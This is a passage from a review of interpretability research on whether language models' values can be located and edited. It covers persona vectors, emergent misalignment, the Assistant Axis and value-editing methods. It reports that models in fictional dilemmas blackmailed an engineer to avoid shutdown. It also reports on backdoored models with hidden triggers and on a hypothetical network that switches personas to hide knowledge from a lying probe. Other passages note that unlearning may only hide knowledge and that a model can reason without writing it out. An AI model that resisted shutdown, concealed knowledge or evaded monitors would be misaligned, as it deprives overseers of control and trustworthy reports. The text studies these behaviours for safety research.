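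Abootorabi and colleagues got the same pattern of results when they reworded all the questions and answers, so the better vectors are unlikely to represent only particular words or a style. The vectors could still represent topics rather than values. People who write about benevolence often write about universalism too, so vectors for those topics would also be close together. A correlation of 0.51 also leaves much of the arrangement unexplained, and the match was weaker in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as a chatbot.

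Han and colleagues have some evidence that goes beyond topics. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering a model towards power made it seek power more and break more ethical rules, while steering it towards benevolence had the opposite effect. But *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that what steered models say can diverge from the strategy they play, so a model that talks about altruism may not play altruistically. It also found that adding a trait and subtracting it had unequal effects, which suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on a single line.

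*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a vector into simpler ones, steers the model with each, and has another model describe how the answers change. This method could reveal whether part of a supposed benevolence vector only makes the text more formal. It could not show whether the rest reflects something the model cares about or a role it is playing. A power vector, for example, might work by making the model play a ruthless character.

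### Traits that come as a package

Several researchers have studied a model's character instead of single values. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Adding one of these vectors causes the matching behaviour. Prompts and further training both change a model's character along the same vectors. The "evil" vector can be broken down into narrower features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so it is more a collection of things that wicked characters do than a single value.

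A persona vector is also a difference between two averages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated procedure can extract one from only a plain-English description of the trait. The procedure sometimes fails, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered a missing direction by using the vector from a related model with different training. Failing to find a trait's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one.

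The best evidence that traits are linked is emergent misalignment, an unintended effect of training. In 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

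To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misbehaving models made them behave better. Many of the other features concerned sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from the text it first trained on. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the new training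 examples more likely, so training strengthens that imitation, along with the character's other tendencies.

A model's habit of writing insecure code can be separated to some extent from its bad character. Retraining on a small amount of good health advice almost eliminated malicious answers from a model that had learned to write insecure code. But the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code.

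*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the search in four open models and found no single location for bad character. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. In Gemma 2 9B, three features each produced a different kind of bad behaviour, from dreams of being worshipped to rigid rules about gender. Randomly chosen features almost never had such effects.

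However, the features that were best at making a good model behave badly were not always good at correcting a bad one. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently correct models across different kinds of harmful training. Vetter and colleagues think correction works best when the feature matches the cause of the misbehaviour. Adding any one of these features is enough to produce bad behaviour, but the model can also behave badly through other mechanisms.

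### The Assistant Axis

Most users encounter a language model as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how this character relates to the others a model can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and swarm, and averaged the activations for each role.

The differences between roles were fairly simple, with 4 to 19 directions accounting for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles the models had fully played.

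Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to take on another identity. When asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

Some conversations move a model along the axis without any steering. Models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, but drifted away when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value along the axis and raised the activations to that level whenever they fell below it. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering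 scores on four tests of ability.

The axis is useful for keeping a model's behaviour stable, but it measures how closely the model keeps to its usual character, not the assistant's values. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant along the axis, yet a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The assistant's honesty or kindness must therefore depend on other things as well.

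The assistant character also seems to draw on what the model learned before it was trained as an assistant. When the researchers took the axis from models trained as assistants and added it to versions trained only to predict text, those versions more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found persona vectors in checkpoints from this earlier stage of training.

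### Whether the values belong to the network or the character

Marks and colleagues propose a general account of such findings. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's honesty is a trait of the Assistant, roughly as indecision is a trait of Hamlet. Gilg and colleagues' work on task preferences starts from the similar idea that the preferences a model shows may be those of its persona.

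Nobody knows how complete this account is, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system, and only the characters that run on it have goals. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop playing it. In between, the network might contain a simple router that chooses which character to play. If training rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the router could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though none of the characters had the goal of keeping users engaged.

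A router would be the closest thing to a central decision-maker in these accounts, because it would select among characters and so among courses of action. It could be very simple. Nobody has found one yet, and the Assistant Axis is not evidence of one, because it shows which character is active but not what selected it.

One experiment tested whether Claude's preferences affect what it writes when it isn't speaking as the Assistant. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a task it likes, a probability puzzle, and tails meant that it would have to do one it doesn't like, helping to poison a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, but the model before Assistant training usually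 gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

The Assistant's preferences clearly affected text that the Assistant was not writing. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, it may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think their evidence settles which explanation is right. They also expect that much longer training could produce goals that belong to no character, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

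Philosophers ask a related question about which thing, if any, would have a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three candidates the strongest: a running instance of the model, a persona within such an instance, and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole. Someone who accepts either persona view could say without contradiction that the Assistant and a villain persona on the same network have different values, and would not need to decide which values are the network's own.

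If all the values belong to the characters that a network portrays, the network uses the same directions for honesty and benevolence to portray both saints and villains. To locate the Assistant's honesty, researchers would then need to find what links honesty to that character. To rely on that honesty, they would need to make sure that the network keeps portraying the Assistant.

If something outside the characters also has goals, examining the Assistant could miss them. Marks and colleagues give the example of a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob's answer is honest, so a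 probe for lying might find nothing, even though the network as a whole contains information about the Olympics that it doesn't reveal.

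## Changing values by editing a network

If researchers knew what makes the Assistant honest, they could try to strengthen that without changing the rest of the network. Attempts at such precise changes began with facts, which are easier to check than values because anyone can ask an edited model which city the Space Needle is in.

### Finding and overwriting a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for finding where a language model holds a fact, and another for overwriting the fact. The search method, causal tracing, is a kind of patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the landmark's name, the probability falls to 0.001. They then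 run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. If the probability recovers, those outputs carry information about the answer. The size of the effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For example, if restoring some outputs raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or 54%. The average effect over many facts was largest in fairly early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited the weights there.

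The last step of an MLP layer multiplies the list of neuron activations, $\mathbf{m}$, by a matrix $W$, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. Suppose that the landmark's name produces the activations $\mathbf{m}_*$, and that the layer would have to output $\mathbf{v}_*$ for the model to answer "Rome". The edit replaces $W$ with

$$W'=W+\frac{(\mathbf{v}_*-W\mathbf{m}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{m}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{m}_*)^{\top}\,\mathbf{m}_*}$$

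The term $\mathbf{v}_*-W\mathbf{m}_*$ is the difference between the output the researchers want and the layer's current output. The rest of the formula ensures that the change completely removes this difference when the activations are $\mathbf{m}_*$. The matrix $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and including it limits the change's effect on other inputs. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same pattern, so the change has rank one.

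A made-up layer with two neurons and one output shows why other inputs are a concern. An output of 1 leads to "Seattle" and −1 to "Rome". Both weights start at 0.5, and the example leaves out $C$. The edit changes both weights to −0.5:

| Subject | Activations | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Pike Place Market, also in Seattle | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.75 |
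| Something unrelated | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

After the edit, the model places the market in Rome along with the Space Needle, because their activations overlap. Researchers therefore test more than the edited sentence. Hase and colleagues measure whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to rewordings of it, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. After an edit to the location of Paris, for example, the model should still place Marseille in France.

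### Why finding a fact does not show where to edit

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that the open model GPT-J produced correctly. They edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

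One reason is that the edit's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this success is also a problem for the idea that an edit replaces something where it is stored. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 still worked.

A plausible explanation is that every layer adds to the same running sum, the residual stream, so an edited layer could add enough "Rome" to outweigh the "Seattle" from other layers without changing whatever produces "Seattle". The model would then not have forgotten the fact the way Henry forgot where the keys were. This explanation also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, since the rank-one edit alters the output vectors of many neurons at once.

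Hase and colleagues then tested whether tracing could predict editing success on other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. It predicted success best when they added noise to the subject's name and edited the model to restore the right answer, which made the task as similar as possible to tracing. Even then, always editing a layer in the early-to-middle range would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

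### Random places that work as well

Researchers often reason in the opposite direction too, concluding that they have found where a model represents something because editing the place they think represents it changes the model's behaviour as they expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness, which is closer to a value than a landmark's location is.

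Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier study on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. The earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steered each one along the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers to questions about common misconceptions more truthful while keeping them informative. As a control, Wang and Veitch steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. This worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

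However, the method used each head's own activations to compute the edit, so a head that carried little information about truth would get a poor edit even if a better one at that head could have worked. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained a small change to make truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely, and allowed it to act only through the heads they were testing. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as the same training without that restriction, but it often worked just as well at the random heads.

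A training algorithm might be able to produce almost any behaviour by editing sixteen heads, so they also tried single heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched the unrestricted training on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If a successful edit proved where truthfulness is located, it would be located in each of these five heads separately.

The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of what the model wrote, so they may have something to do with what the model represents as true. This is also one behaviour in one fairly small model. But a single counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unsafe, and it is easy to see how such cases can arise. Later layers can read whatever a head writes into the residual stream, so a trained edit can make a head send a signal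 that it never sends on its own. Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction in GPT-2 worked in much the same way.

A successful edit therefore does not prove that researchers have found where a network represents something, and knowing where the representation is does not tell them where an edit will work best. This helps people who only want a more truthful model, because edits in many places will work, but it makes editing less useful for finding out where a model's values are.

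### Pushing activations towards a value

Two studies have tried to strengthen each of Schwartz's ten values in language models. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier method, a form of steering called ConVA, in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They get the direction for each value from a linear classifier trained on 100 pairs of short texts. When they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, the texts with it kept mentioning "online", "digital" and "financial" matters. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each text so that the people in it acted on the opposite value in the same setting.

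Most steering methods add the same amount of a direction everywhere. ConVA calculates the smallest push that makes the classifier confident enough that the value is present. If the classifier gives activations $\mathbf{h}$ the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$, and the researchers want it to assign a probability of at least $P_0$, the push is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P_0}{1-P_0}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

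Suppose $P_0$ is 90%, which corresponds to a score of 2.2, and $\mathbf{w}$ has length 2. A token with a score of −1 gets a push of (2.2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.6. A token with a score of 3 is already past the threshold, so it gets no push.

The tests used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal celebrations. Three people judged whether answers from Llama-2-7b-chat put the chosen value first. They judged that 79% to 87% of answers did so with ConVA, compared with 47% to 52% with an older steering method that uses the difference between two averages, and 30% to 43% when a prompt told the model to play someone with that value. ConVA also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

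The edit severely damaged the model's other abilities. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues brought it back to 45.5% by adding a gate, a separate classifier that applies the edit only when a request involves values. The gate protects the model by leaving it unedited most of the time, not by making the edit more precise.

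The gate also limits what the edit can achieve. Someone who values security locks the door without being asked about security. But if a user asked the edited model to write a login page, the gate might classify the request as unrelated to values, and the model would write the page exactly as before. Jin and colleagues chose the four MMLU subjects, which included business ethics, because they considered these subjects unrelated to all ten values.

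### Scaling selected neurons

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, try to be more selective. Their method, NeVA, uses the same training texts to find a direction for a value, then selects the MLP neurons whose output vectors point most strongly along or against it, usually 3% of the neurons in the middle layers. While the model runs, NeVA rescales those neurons' activations instead of adding the direction, and leaves the weights unchanged.

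A neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. NeVA therefore strengthens whatever pushes the stream towards the value and weakens whatever pushes it away. With the usual strength of 0.9, it multiplies helpful activations by 1.9 and harmful ones by 0.1:

| Neuron's output vector | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Points towards the value | 2 | 3.8 |
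| Points towards the value | −2 | −0.2 |
| Points away from the value | 2 | 0.2 |
| Points away from the value | −2 | −3.8 |

The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct put achievement first in 6% of its answers to the test questions about that value. This rose to 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. Selecting 5% of the neurons instead of 3% raised it to 64%, but more of the answers contained grammatical mistakes. NeVA did better than the other methods on all ten values. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 65.7% to 64.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 0.2 points.

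The two studies report quite different results for ConVA. Yang and colleagues found that running it without its gate lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by only 1.6 points, whereas Jin and colleagues had found a drop of about 20 points. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it also barely strengthened some values, including power and conformity. The main results come from different language models, and different models judged the answers. Each study also found its own method to be the best. Neither set of figures is likely to hold for another model.

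As a control, Yang and colleagues rescaled the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and the model's behavior barely changed. This shows that the choice of neurons matters for this kind of edit, but not that the value is located in them, because Wang and Veitch's random heads also looked useless until someone trained a better edit for them.

### Side effects on other values

Yang and colleagues' main concern was what they call value leakage, in which strengthening one value also strengthens others. They measured it as a ratio. If editing a model for benevolence makes it put benevolence first 40 percentage points more often, and editing it for achievement raises that rate by 20 points, the leakage from achievement to benevolence is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of values, leakage was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA.

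NeVA's advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because the ratio divides by how much each method can raise a value directly, and NeVA generally raises values more. For achievement, ConVA's gain was 22 points and NeVA's was 46, so an accidental rise of 10 points would count as 0.45 for ConVA and 0.22 for NeVA. The measure also ignores decreases, so an edit for achievement that lowered a model's benevolence score would count as zero leakage.

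Even taken at face value, 0.402 is far from functional discreteness. On average, a value that nobody meant to change rose by two-fifths as much as it would have if edited on purpose. With NeVA, most of this leakage stayed among related values, such as benevolence and universalism. This is not obviously a fault, because these values tend to go together in people, and someone who came to care more about friends and family might well care more about strangers too. Judging how much leakage is too much requires knowing what else should change when a value does.

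### Why a value is harder to edit than a fact

The same difficulty arises for facts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024) that editing a fact is a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without settling how it should work. If a model comes to believe that the Space Needle is in Rome, it should presumably also believe that the Space Needle is in Italy. But the tower was built for a world's fair in Seattle, so it is unclear whether the model should now believe that the fair took place in Rome, that someone moved the tower, or that there was no fair. To get a clear standard for at least some cases, Hase and colleagues built an artificial set of facts and calculated how an ideal reasoner would revise its probabilities, and they found that language models fell short of that standard.

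Researchers editing a fact can at least write down the sentence that should become true and many of the questions it should affect, but nobody can list all the situations in which honesty matters. An edit for honesty should change what a model says about its own mistakes, how it summarises a report, and whether it fakes a test result 300 steps into a programming task. It should also work in situations that neither the researchers nor the training texts anticipated.

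The tests of ConVA and NeVA fall far short of this. GPT-4o wrote both the texts that Jin and colleagues used to find the directions and the questions they used to test the edits. Yang and colleagues reused both. The texts describe someone's actions, while the questions require the model to give advice. But the questions stay close to the same everyday themes, and each requires only a single answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether an edit lasts through a longer conversation.

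Values can also conflict with one another. Ten values form 45 pairs, and for each pair a model needs a way to settle conflicts, which may depend on the stakes. Jin and colleagues found in early experiments that existing methods for controlling several concepts at once were not good at giving values particular weights. Yang and colleagues expect that simply combining their edits for different values could produce unstable results.

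The test's definition of success avoids this issue by rewarding one-sided answers. Under the judge model's instructions, an answer that sets out to consider the pros and cons does not count as putting the value first. One test question asks whether David should help a friend move house if it means missing a weekend away with his partner. The model with NeVA's edit for benevolence began with "Of course!" and suggested ways to help with the packing and transport. The model with ConVA's edit started to list considerations, so it would have failed. Yet a benevolent person might think about the partner too. NeVA's edit produces something more like enthusiasm for one consideration here than a value that the model weighs against others.

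It is also unclear whose value such an edit changes. If a network uses the same directions to portray many characters, strengthening benevolence could affect all of them, including fictional characters that a user wanted to be cruel. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues raise a similar problem for editing facts, since a model that imitates many speakers may not have one set of beliefs to revise.

A planner with a separately stored goal would avoid much of this trouble, because replacing that goal would redirect every plan it made. But researchers have found planners only in networks that play games, and even there the goal could not simply be replaced.

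### Changing values by training

Training can change a network's values without anyone locating them first, because the algorithm adjusts whichever weights help. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, training was the weaker method. It strengthened some values very little and lowered the MMLU scores of three models by 2 to 3 points each. But they trained only small added modules on one existing dataset, so their results are a poor guide to what a developer with far more data could do.

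Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after training. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits, such as misbehaving only when a hidden trigger appears, or becoming malicious in general after training on narrow bad examples. They found that this training reused functions the neurons had acquired when the model first learned to predict text. Training may therefore be more like NeVA than it seems, since both appear to work largely by changing how much a model uses functions it already has, though training can adjust all the parts together and check the effect on the output at every step.

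The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the trained models. By choosing neurons based on their descriptions, the researchers could steer behaviour about as well as with methods that need labelled examples. But most of the methods they tested for making a model forget something appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that no longer shows a bad value might likewise still have what it needs to act on that value.

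Whether training can instil a value depends on how far its effects reach beyond the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that models sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on the test dilemmas, but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour.

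Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. It reduced the model's misbehaviour on one test to about zero, even though the model itself faced the dilemma in that test. Training models on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. These results suggest that training carries over better to new situations when it includes reasons for acting well than when it only teaches the right response to one kind of case. They are some of the best evidence so far that developers can change something broad enough to call a value, and this evidence does not depend on knowing where in the network the change took place.

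Other attempts have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its final training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or carried out tasks, documents about good AIs and documents about bad ones led to similar results. Training on documents about good behaviour is therefore not always enough, although something similar helped Claude.

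Known faults seem easier to correct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten of them, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the fault on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could tell whether an idea was working because existing tests measured all ten faults. They would not have that feedback for a fault that appears only in situations nobody has tested.

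In December, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from inside one company and not a measurement, but it concerns models that their developers can train however they like. It is compatible with the better results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carry over and others do not.

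A trait that appears only in narrow contexts is closer to a habit than to a value, and we cannot distinguish the two by testing only in those contexts. Reading what a model writes may not reveal the difference either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The interpretability team has therefore made it a priority to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not write out, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.
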